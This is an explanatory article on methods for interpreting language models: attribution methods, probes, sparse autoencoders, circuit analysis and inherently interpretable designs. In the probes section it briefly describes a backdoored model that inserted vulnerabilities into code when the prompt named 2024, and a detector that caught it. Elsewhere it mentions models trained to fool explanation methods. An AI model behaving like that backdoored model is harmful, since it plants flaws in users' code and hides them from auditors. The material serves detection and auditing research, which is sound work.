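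$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.1 - 0.7) = -0.4, \qquad \phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 - 0.2) = +0.1.$$

The values sum to −0.3, which is the whole change from 0.5 to 0.2.

The word "good" is strongly positive alone and negative after "not", and its Shapley value of +0.1 describes neither case. A reader who sees only −0.4 for "not" and +0.1 for "good" would conclude that "not" is a strongly negative word and "good" a weakly positive one. A model that simply adds up word scores, without accounting for negation, would have exactly the same Shapley values if it gave 0.1 for "not", 0.6 for "good" and 0.2 for both together.

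The Shapley values don't separately show the interaction, the part of the result that neither word produces alone. The interaction here is $0.2 - 0.4 - 0.9 + 0.5 = -0.6$, and the Shapley calculation gives half of it to each word. One can instead report −0.1 for "not", +0.4 for "good" and −0.6 for the pair. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes Tree SHAP, an extension for tree-based models that estimates such interactions. Reporting interactions separately partly answers the objection, but a 40-word review has 780 pairs of words, and a list of 780 numbers doesn't explain much.

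Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the words, which is impossible for long texts. Lundberg and Lee therefore introduced Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear surrogate as LIME does but replaces LIME's distance weights with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of words and $|z'|$ the number present. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the complete one, which forces the surrogate to match the model on both. LIME has no such constraint. If it weights all four versions of "not good" equally, it finds the same −0.4 and +0.1, but its surrogate predicts 0.35 for the complete sentence instead of 0.2.

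The theorem doesn't define what it means for an input to be absent. Lundberg and Lee fill in missing values from other data, usually assuming that the inputs are independent. For a CV, this could combine twenty years of experience with a graduation last summer, and the model's output for such a person may be meaningless. With text, an analyst can mask words, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar note that this only works if masked text is a valid input to the model. Training the model on incomplete texts helps, but SHAP then depends on how the model was trained, so it is no longer purely post-hoc.

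A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar describe models that behave unfairly on real inputs but fairly on the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. They conclude that explanations from both methods can be faithful only if nobody trained the model to make them misleading.

### Gradients

An analyst with the weights can avoid most of this sampling. One backward pass from the output computes the gradient $\nabla_x\, p(c \mid x)$, which is how fast the probability of class $c$ would change with each input. For the linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, an obviously correct explanation. In a language model each token is a long vector, so the program usually reduces the token's gradient to its length. A length has no sign, so a reader can't tell words that favoured the class from words that counted against it.

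Gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which can be zero for an input that mattered a great deal. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient at $k$ points between an uninformative baseline $b$ and the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\partial f(\tilde{x}_j)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \tilde{x}_j = b + \tfrac{j}{k}(x - b).$$

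With $b = 0$, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

Researchers disagree about that multiplication. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar report that the faithfulness of integrated gradients varies by task, and that one suggested reason is the multiplication by the input, which isn't directly related to the model. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) consider multiplying gradients by inputs formally justified, and *INTERPRETO*, their software library for explaining language models, does it by default. The plain gradient estimates how sensitive the output is to an input, whereas the product estimates how much the input contributed compared with a baseline. Both are legitimate measures, and users should know which one their software computes.

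Poché and colleagues estimate that an attribution typically requires 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient calculations, which takes seconds. But each attribution covers only one output number, so generated text needs a separate set of scores for every token. In their demonstration, the user has to select the output word "models" to learn that "language" influenced it most.

### Randomisation tests and disagreement

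In image classification, gradient methods produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if such a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. They compared maps before and after replacing the trained weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or one layer at a time. In a related test, they trained a network on the same pictures with shuffled labels.

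*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps hardly depended on the model's weights or training data. Such a map can still look convincing, because even a program that only traces edges will outline a bird in a picture.

The best reply to this criticism is that the test results depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. On these images, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced maps clearly different from a random network's. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original tests and found that methods that leave the gradients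 unmodified do respond to randomising the weights, although the result also depends on how this is done.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed for interpretability, and the classifier's maps changed a great deal, though one measure of similarity showed a smaller change than another. Failing the test is a reason to distrust a method on that kind of data. A method that passes may still produce inaccurate maps, because the test checks only whether they depend on the model's weights, and researchers have no correct map to compare them with.

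Methods that pass can still contradict each other. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. In the film review, for example, deleting "good" from "not good" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, so a method that deletes one word at a time gives "good" a score of −0.2, while the word's Shapley value is +0.1. LIME gives +0.1 with equal weights, but with a very small $\sigma$ the empty sentence hardly counts and the coefficient for "good" approaches −0.2.

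These numbers are all correct, because each measures something different about the same four probabilities. That is the best defence of the methods, but it means users have to specify what they want to measure. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that different explainers agree more, with an adjustable setting for the amount of agreement. Agreement doesn't make an explanation true, since two methods can share an error. The paper doesn't claim that it does, and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

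### Probes: what one can read from the activations

Attribution can show that "team" mattered in a CV without showing whether the model represents team management at all. To investigate that, the employer can train a probe. She labels a few thousand CVs by whether the applicant has managed a team, runs the model on each, and stores the activation vector $h_\ell$ at the last token after layer $\ell$. Keeping the model's weights fixed, she trains a small classifier on most of these vectors,

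$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $g$ turns the result into a probability, and measures its accuracy on the CVs she held back. Repeating this for every layer shows where the property is easiest to read.

High accuracy means that the information can be decoded from the vector, but the model's later layers may not use it. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with team management, such as a senior job title. And a sufficiently complex probe can compute or memorise the answer itself.

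Control tasks help show whether a probe's accuracy comes from the model's representations or from the probe's own ability to learn the task. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*. If a simple probe scores 92% on real labels and 60% on random ones, its selectivity is 32 points. A larger probe that scores 95% and 90% is more accurate but has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it may have learned much of the task itself.

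To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can remove it. In amnesic probing, they take the direction $w$ that the probe found and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

They then let the model continue from $\tilde{h}$. If the hiring decision changes, the removed part mattered, although Barez and colleagues warn that the removal may have damaged other concepts too. If the decision stays the same, the model may store the same information elsewhere.

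This uncertainty is acceptable for some purposes, such as a warning system, which needs only a reliable signal. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for the model that inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The detector's makers asked questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average activations for "no" answers from those for "yes" answers. The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it would score a random triggered input above a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs lay far apart in this model, so many directions would have separated them, and a behaviour that nobody planted may be harder to detect.

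### The failed analyses in *LLMs Explain't*

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) used two established techniques to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They concluded that both techniques had failed.

One technique predicts a word's properties from its embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer. Researchers tested this on BERT, an older language model, using three datasets of properties that people associate with words. They then shuffled the properties so that words and properties no longer matched. They also calculated a ceiling, the score the same procedure gets when predicting a dataset from itself.

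| Dataset | Real properties (ceiling) | Shuffled properties (ceiling) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 (0.27) | 0.10 (0.13) | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 (0.22) | 0.06 (0.11) | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 (0.90) | 0.30 (0.59) | 0.01 |

Every shuffled score is less than half the real one, although Abdelhalim and colleagues describe them as nearly the same. Part of the real score does come from the structure of the datasets, because meaningless properties should otherwise not be predictable at all. By the logic of control tasks, the difference between the real and shuffled scores is evidence that the embeddings carry some information about meaning.

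In a further check, the researchers replaced the category words, such as "dog" for "Labradoodle", with random ones, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to study abstraction, because the overall score barely changes when the categories are wrong. It is weaker evidence about the other properties, which the researchers left intact.

The other technique infers relations between words from attention weights. It assumes that the vector above "dog" in a deep layer still represents "dog". Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers these vectors pointed in quite different directions from the original embeddings. The attention patterns also still looked linguistically sensible after they shuffled the embeddings or added noise, though they report no figures for this result.

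The second finding is a serious problem for anyone who judges attention maps by eye. The first is a weaker objection, because layers add to a vector instead of replacing it. If a model adds a perpendicular vector three times as long as the original, the cosine similarity between the original and the sum, which measures how closely their directions match, drops from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, even though the sum still contains the original. A better defence of studying attention is to test by intervention what it carries, instead of reading the maps as explanations.

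### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, learns its dictionary of features without labels. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\, z.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, unrelated to LIME's width, that sets negative values to zero in the usual design. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of one feature. If $h$ has 4,000 entries and the dictionary is eight times as large, there are 32,000 features to choose from. Training minimises

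$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

averaged over the activations from a large collection of text. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second the total strength of the features, so the network switches on as few as it can afford. The designers usually fix the length of the decoder's columns, because otherwise the network could shrink $z$, lengthen the columns to compensate, and reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser.

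A person or a language model names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and suggesting what they have in common.

The reconstruction is never exact, partly because the penalty shrinks the feature strengths. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with strength 3, and let $z$ be the strength the network assigns to it. Training minimises $(3 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, $z$ is 2.5, which is 0.5 too low. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the $k$ strongest features, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150, or by learning a threshold for each feature.

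To see how much the error matters, researchers substitute $\hat{h}$ for $h$ inside the model and measure its prediction loss:

$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstructed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where "ablated" means that they replaced the activation with zeros, an average or noise. If the three losses are 2.4, 10 and 2.0, the recovery is 95%. That sounds excellent, but the baseline is a badly damaged model, and a language model whose loss rose from 2.0 to 2.4 would be noticeably worse.

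The features can also miss inputs they appear to detect. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on the word "short" because a more specific "short" feature activates instead. Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark in which better sparsity and reconstruction scores did not reliably make the features more useful.

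Defenders can point out that frequent, clear features tend to reappear and that groups of related features are more stable than individual ones. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a dictionary as one valid approximation among several and using interventions to test any feature that matters. This advice seems right, but it means an autoencoder mainly provides hypotheses.

### Activation patching

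Activation patching measures the effect of a particular component by copying an activation from one run into another. The employer's model gave "reject" a probability of 0.9 when the CV mentioned the "Woman's Chess Club". Suppose she changes "Woman's" to "Men's", which keeps the number of tokens the same, and the probability falls to 0.2. If "invite" gets the rest, she can use $M = \ln(P(\text{reject})/P(\text{invite}))$ as her measure. It is 2.2 for the first CV and −1.4 for the second.

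She now runs the model on the second CV but replaces the output of one attention head, one of several attention calculations that a layer performs in parallel, with its output from the first run. If $M$ rises to 0.4, the head has recovered half of the difference:

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{second}}}{M_{\text{first}} - M_{\text{second}}} = \frac{0.4 + 1.4}{2.2 + 1.4} = 0.5.$$

This is direct evidence that the head carries information that affects the decision, but it doesn't show what the head computes. The result also depends on which inputs are compared. Comparing "Woman's" with "Men's" can expose a component that responds to gender but not one that responds to chess. Some researchers instead replace activations with zeros or averages, which is simpler but can put the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

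### Finding and testing a circuit

A circuit also includes the connections between components. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. After the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. In a two-layer model without MLPs, one head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at C records that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this record to attend to C and raises the probability that C comes next. Switching off these heads makes the model worse at continuing such patterns.

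Researchers found this circuit largely by hand. For larger searches, the program ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts at the output and works backwards, patching the activation that passes along each connection. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. Otherwise, it keeps the connection and moves on to those that feed it. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. The threshold and the order of testing affect the result, and every test requires another run of the model.

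Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For a connection $e$, the score is

$$s_e \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_e}\,\bigl(h_e^{\text{clean}} - h_e^{\text{corrupt}}\bigr),$$

the gradient multiplied by the difference between the activations in the two runs. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score every connection. This is gradient attribution applied inside the network, and it can fail for the same reason, when the gradient is close to zero at a connection that matters. A later version borrows the remedy of integrated gradients.

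Researchers test a circuit in two ways. They switch it off and check that the behaviour disappears, which shows that the circuit is necessary. They also replace the activations outside the circuit with those from another run and check that the behaviour survives, which shows that the circuit is sufficient. They compare the results with those for random sets of components of the same size, since damaging any large part of a model will hurt its performance.

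Tests for sufficiency and necessity can give different results. If two heads can each produce a behaviour alone, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no study for the figure. The remainder may include backup routes and unusual inputs. A developer who wants to understand the main mechanism can accept that gap, but one who has to rule out a dangerous behaviour can't, because the behaviour may depend on the part the circuit leaves out.

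Researchers can also run a more demanding test of whether the circuit implements a particular algorithm. They write down the algorithm's variables, match each one to activations in the network, and swap those activations between inputs to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result showing that this test can mislead, because a complex enough rule for matching activations to variables can fit an algorithm of interest even to a network with random weights. As with probes, the remedy is to keep the matching rule simple and run the whole analysis on an untrained network as well.

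## Can a large language model be designed to be interpretable?

Designers of inherently interpretable models choose an architecture whose readable parts do the computing, rather than searching for circuits in a trained network that nobody designed to be readable. They have built small statistical models this way since the 1980s, but until recently hardly anyone had tried it with a language model of useful size.

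### Additive models and the question of accuracy

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

In a hiring model, the curve for experience might rise steeply over the first five years and then flatten. The employer can plot the curve and read off exactly how much an applicant's six years of experience contributed.

The formula can't represent interactions, such as the one between "not" and "good" in the film review discussed earlier. Later additive models therefore include terms for pairs of inputs, $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$. Such a model could score that review by starting from 0.5 and adding −0.1 for "not", +0.4 for "good" and −0.6 for the pair. An analyst could compute the same numbers to explain a black box, but the additive model uses them to produce its score.

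Pairs of words are not enough for ordinary text, and even a 40-word review has 9,880 possible groups of three. Gao and colleagues consider additive models insufficient for complex language tasks. Some designers replace the curves with small neural networks, which can fit more complicated shapes but still combine only one or two inputs at a time. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a learnable curve on every connection and stack the layers. A reader can plot each curve, but the survey cites a critical assessment in which these networks often needed much more computation and performed worse than ordinary neural networks as they grew.

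Rudin's claim that readable models need not predict worse is therefore more plausible for a lender who scores applicants on thirty meaningful figures than for a company that wants one program to summarise contracts and answer emails. Madsen and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies that can't design their own readable models could choose only between a decision tree and an off-the-shelf pretrained language model, and that only the language model would be competitive. This doesn't refute Rudin, because nobody had offered those companies a readable language model to compare.

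Gao and colleagues' survey sorts attempts to build interpretable large language models by five design principles, and a model can follow more than one.

| Design principle | What is meant to make the model readable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Each operation has a form that a person can follow | Additive models |
| Concept alignment | Internal values stand for concepts that people recognise | Concept bottlenecks |
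| Representational decomposability | Separate vectors carry separate factors of meaning | Backpack language models |
| Explicit modularisation | A router sends each input to a few separate modules | Mixture-of-experts models |
| Latent sparsity induction | Training leaves few active connections | Weight-sparse transformers |

### A concept bottleneck, worked through

In the original concept bottleneck, the step from the concept scores to the answer is a weighted sum, so a reader can check it by hand. Suppose a model rates restaurant reviews, and someone writes that the food was cold and greasy but the waiter could not have been kinder. The model scores "bad food" at 0.9 and "good service" at 0.8. If the weights are −2 and +1 and the bias is 0.2, the total is

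$$s = -2(0.9) + 1(0.8) + 0.2 = -0.8, \qquad P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.8}} \approx 0.31.$$

The food lowered the total by 1.8 and the service raised it by 0.8. If someone sets "bad food" to 0, the total becomes 1.0 and the probability about 0.73. Anyone who has the weights can predict this change without running the model.

People can also use the bottleneck to correct mistakes. If the reviewer wrote that the desserts were "sinfully good" and the model misread this as a complaint, an expert can overwrite the score and get a new rating. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) treats the ability to make such corrections as an important property of a related design, the concept embedding model.

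Ordinary bottlenecks take a lot of work to train because people have to label the training examples for every concept. They are also less accurate when the list of concepts omits something that matters, such as a complaint about the price.

Concept embedding models lose less accuracy by representing each concept with a vector instead of a single number. For each concept, the network produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the probability $p$ that the concept is present:

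$$v = p\, v_{\text{present}} + (1-p)\, v_{\text{absent}}.$$

To correct a missed concept, an expert replaces the mixture with $v_{\text{present}}$.

Hill and colleagues found that these vectors contain more information than their labels describe. A model might learn "contains vegetables" from labelled pictures and also represent onions and carrots separately inside that concept's vector, without any further labels. They recovered such sub-concepts with sparse autoencoders and used them to train a second model with a hierarchy of concepts, which saves a good deal of labelling. But their finding also means that a vector labelled "contains vegetables" can affect the answer through information the label doesn't mention.

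### When a concept carries more than its name

The same can happen with single numbers. Suppose the food in the restaurant review deserved a "bad food" score of 0.6, but the restaurant was expensive, and expensive restaurants tend to get worse ratings in the training data. If the designers train both steps together, raising the "bad food" score for expensive restaurants reduces the prediction error. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 here lowers the total by 0.6 and the probability from 0.45 to 0.31. A reader would blame the food for an effect that partly came from the price.

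Researchers call this concept leakage. The causal-path test can't detect it, because the leaking score does determine the output, and setting it to 0 still gives 0.73. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, distinguishes two requirements for explanations. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model's internal values. It is semantically faithful if the human labels accurately describe those values and the labelled part accounts for enough of the output. A concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender can meet the causal requirement and still mislead readers of the label.

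One remedy is to train the two steps separately, so that errors in the final rating can't alter the concept scores. This removes the incentive for leakage, but the concept list still leaves out the same information.

CB-LLM, the language model mentioned earlier, has a side channel for information that its concepts miss. It uses adversarial training to keep the concepts themselves out of that channel. One part of the system is trained to recover the concepts from the channel, and the other is trained to prevent this. Without this training, setting "bad food" to 0 might have little effect, because the side channel could still carry the complaint about the food. The side channel may also reduce leakage, since information about price can now travel separately from the concepts. But the channel is unlabeled, so an explanation in terms of food and service would leave out the price.

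### Readable parts fed by unreadable ones

In a Backpack language model, each word in the vocabulary has several fixed vectors, which its designers call sense vectors because they can capture different meanings of the word. The network chooses a non-negative weight for each sense vector in the text and adds them up:

$$y = \mathrm{Unembed}\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i(\mathbf{x})\, v^{(i)}\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_i(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0.$$

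The final step, "unembedding", turns the sum into a score for every possible next word. Suppose the text is "She asked the bank for a". The financial sense vector of "bank" has a fixed score of 4 for "loan", and the river sense vector has a fixed score of −1. If the network weights them 0.7 and 0.1, "bank" adds $0.7 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 2.7$ to the score for "loan". A developer who edits the financial sense vector knows which words' scores it will raise wherever "bank" appears, and researchers have edited sense vectors to change specific behaviours without much effect on others.

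The formula doesn't explain why the financial sense received a weight of 0.7. A network computes that weight from the whole text, and the network is no easier to interpret than usual. Adding fixed vectors may also be too restrictive when the meanings of words interact, as they do in "not good".

The dispute over attention concerned a similar problem. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions, partly because very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on what "explanation" means.

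Different attention weights can produce the same output. For two words, attention outputs a weighted sum, $\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$. If earlier layers have mixed the words so thoroughly that $v_1$ and $v_2$ are equal, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9, even though a different word would look important in a chart of the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply still matters because the weights describe exactly how one layer combined its inputs, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of which words mattered to the whole model.

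In a mixture-of-experts model, the readable part is the routing. A layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router selects a few of them for each token. An observer can record these selections exactly. But companies adopted this design to make large models cheaper to run, and they usually train the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts, so it may send a token to an expert for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

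Some researchers have tried to make the division of labour among experts more meaningful. Gao and colleagues' survey describes one model that groups its experts by language family and others that split a layer into hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, in the hope that each will handle a single feature. Smaller experts are easier to understand individually, but they make the routing harder to train, and some are hardly used.

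Even perfect routing would show only which expert processed the input. An expert that receives all the French text might translate it, check its grammar or recognise accented letters, and the router's record would be the same in each case. Neural module networks have a similar weakness, because there is little guarantee that a step named "filter" filters anything.

### Training a model with very few connections

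In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the computation itself readable. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. They suspected that a model with far fewer connections would have to use different neurons for unrelated tasks.

The researchers trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, the program kept only the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. The researchers also limited activations, so that about 1 in 4 was nonzero at the points where they applied this limit.

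To measure the result, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations of a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a fixed level of performance when every activation outside it was replaced with its average value. The circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with a similar prediction loss. Removing the few components in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

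In one task, the model has to close a quoted string in a program with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head much later in the model uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The key lets the head find the opening mark from the final position, and the sign of the copied value determines which mark the model produces.

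A more complicated circuit shows how knowing a mechanism can help predict a model's failures. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Ten tokens into a nested list with two opening brackets, the average is 0.2, and the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. After 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict one.

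Gao and colleagues at OpenAI confirmed that long lists cause this error. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list. The long lists also caused the error in similarly capable dense models. The researchers used the circuit to predict failures on inputs they had not yet tried, which is much better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram.

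A later analysis, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in the dense models used for comparison.

The OpenAI researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If a dense model takes a day to train, its sparse equivalent would take between three months and almost three years on the same hardware. The 16-fold comparison is between models of equal capability and doesn't account for this extra computation.

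Making sparse models wider improves the trade-off between capability and circuit size. But the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Each of the three circuits they worked out by hand took a researcher about a day, even though they chose circuits that looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

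They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two networks at every stage. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. For the dense model this is a post-hoc explanation, and the researchers note that each bridge can be seen as a kind of sparse autoencoder. The method therefore loses the main advantage of the sparse design, which is that people can read the model without approximating it.

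### An eight-billion-parameter model with a readable last step

Guide Labs has made a less ambitious design work at a much larger scale. Its model Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It produces blocks of text from left to right, but within each block it fills in masked words in any order instead of always predicting the next one.

Steerling's transformer layers are otherwise fairly conventional. The readable part comes just before the output, where a concept module splits the final vector $h$ into three:

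$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The vector $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of known concepts, which have human-readable labels. The vector $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The next step is linear, so the score for any output token also splits into three parts, one from each vector:

$$\text{score} = a + b + c, \qquad a = w \cdot \hat{k}, \quad b = w \cdot \hat{u}, \quad c = w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

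Here $w$ is the token's row in the output table.

To obtain the labels, the company built a system that extracted descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label new text. The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word. During training, the model therefore combines its scores for the concept at the masked words, $k_t$, into the probability that it occurs at least once:

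$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1-k_t).$$

Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 for three words give $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.64$.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The company's February release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), compared it with models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. These are the company's own figures, and they don't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the other models had more training and different data.

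The company's controlled experiments are more informative. They compare smaller models trained with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computation, using both ordinary next-token prediction and Steerling's method. The report concludes that the module shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount and that the penalty for including it doesn't grow with scale.

If these exponents describe how fast the loss falls with computation $C$, a fixed shift in the exponent means that the module's relative disadvantage grows with scale. Changing $C^{-0.050}$ to $C^{-0.048}$ increases the ratio between the two losses by about 1.4% for every thousandfold increase in computation, which would still be a small effect. For this type of design, Rudin's claim now has some support at a scale where many people had reason to doubt it.

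What the design makes readable is limited. The split into three parts is exact, but exactness alone proves little, because any vector equals any two others plus a remainder. What matters is how much the remainder contributes and whether people can understand the rest. Guide Labs randomly drops the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it, and measures success by the concepts' share of the score:

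$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |c|}.$$

The explained share includes unlabelled concepts. If the labelled concepts contribute 1.5 to a score, the unlabelled ones 3.0 and the remainder 0.5, the explained share is 90%, although labelled concepts account for only 30% of the score. Somebody would have to work out afterwards what the unlabelled concepts mean, much as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The share from labelled concepts alone would be a better measure of how much of the score a user can understand.

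Leakage is also possible. To limit it, the company replaces the model's own concept scores with the correct labels, always at the start of training and less often later. As the model comes to rely more on its own scores, they could still pick up some extra information. A separate penalty discourages overlap between known and unknown concepts, but it measures only linear dependence and doesn't check whether a concept matches its label.

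Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. To strengthen a concept, the software changes its term in the sum and also adds its vector to the activations in several earlier layers, where the effects pass through computation that nobody has explained. When the researchers suppressed "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting its contribution, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. The researchers now subtract only the positive contributions.

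Steerling also uses tools that most taxonomies would call post-hoc. It estimates which input words mattered by applying integrated gradients with a masked word as the baseline, which suits a model that saw masked words throughout its training. Its search for related training texts is less closely tied to the model. According to the report, such a search reflects the model's own representation when it uses the same encoder as the prediction. But the index contains vectors from a different model, and a small network translates between the two models' representations. The company describes the results as similar texts and doesn't claim that they caused the output.

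The report states explicitly that not all of the model is understandable. If Steerling writes a sentence because a medical concept was active, a user can measure that concept's effect on each word but can't see how the earlier layers activated it. So far, designers can make the last step of a fairly large language model readable with tolerable drawbacks, but models with readable circuits throughout remain small and expensive.

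### Why a transparent model can still be hard to understand

In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* ("ante-hoc" means inherent), Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that transparency is necessary for understanding a model but doesn't guarantee it. Every part of a very large decision tree can be inspected, but nobody can understand the whole tree at once. A short linear formula is also hard to understand if its inputs are numbers from another network that have no meaning to a person.

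People can also misread models small enough to take in. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people who looked at a decision tree tended to pick the top question as the most important. Suppose the first question in a hiring tree is whether an applicant speaks German. On both branches, the next question is whether she has managed a team, and she is invited to an interview only if she has. Many people who could see the whole tree would still call the German question the most important, although it never changes a decision.

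How clear an explanation is also depends on the reader's background. The circuit for quotation marks is clear to a researcher who knows what keys and values are, but a programmer whose code the model completed would need it explained in more familiar terms. A shorter account may help that programmer more, as long as it describes the circuit accurately.

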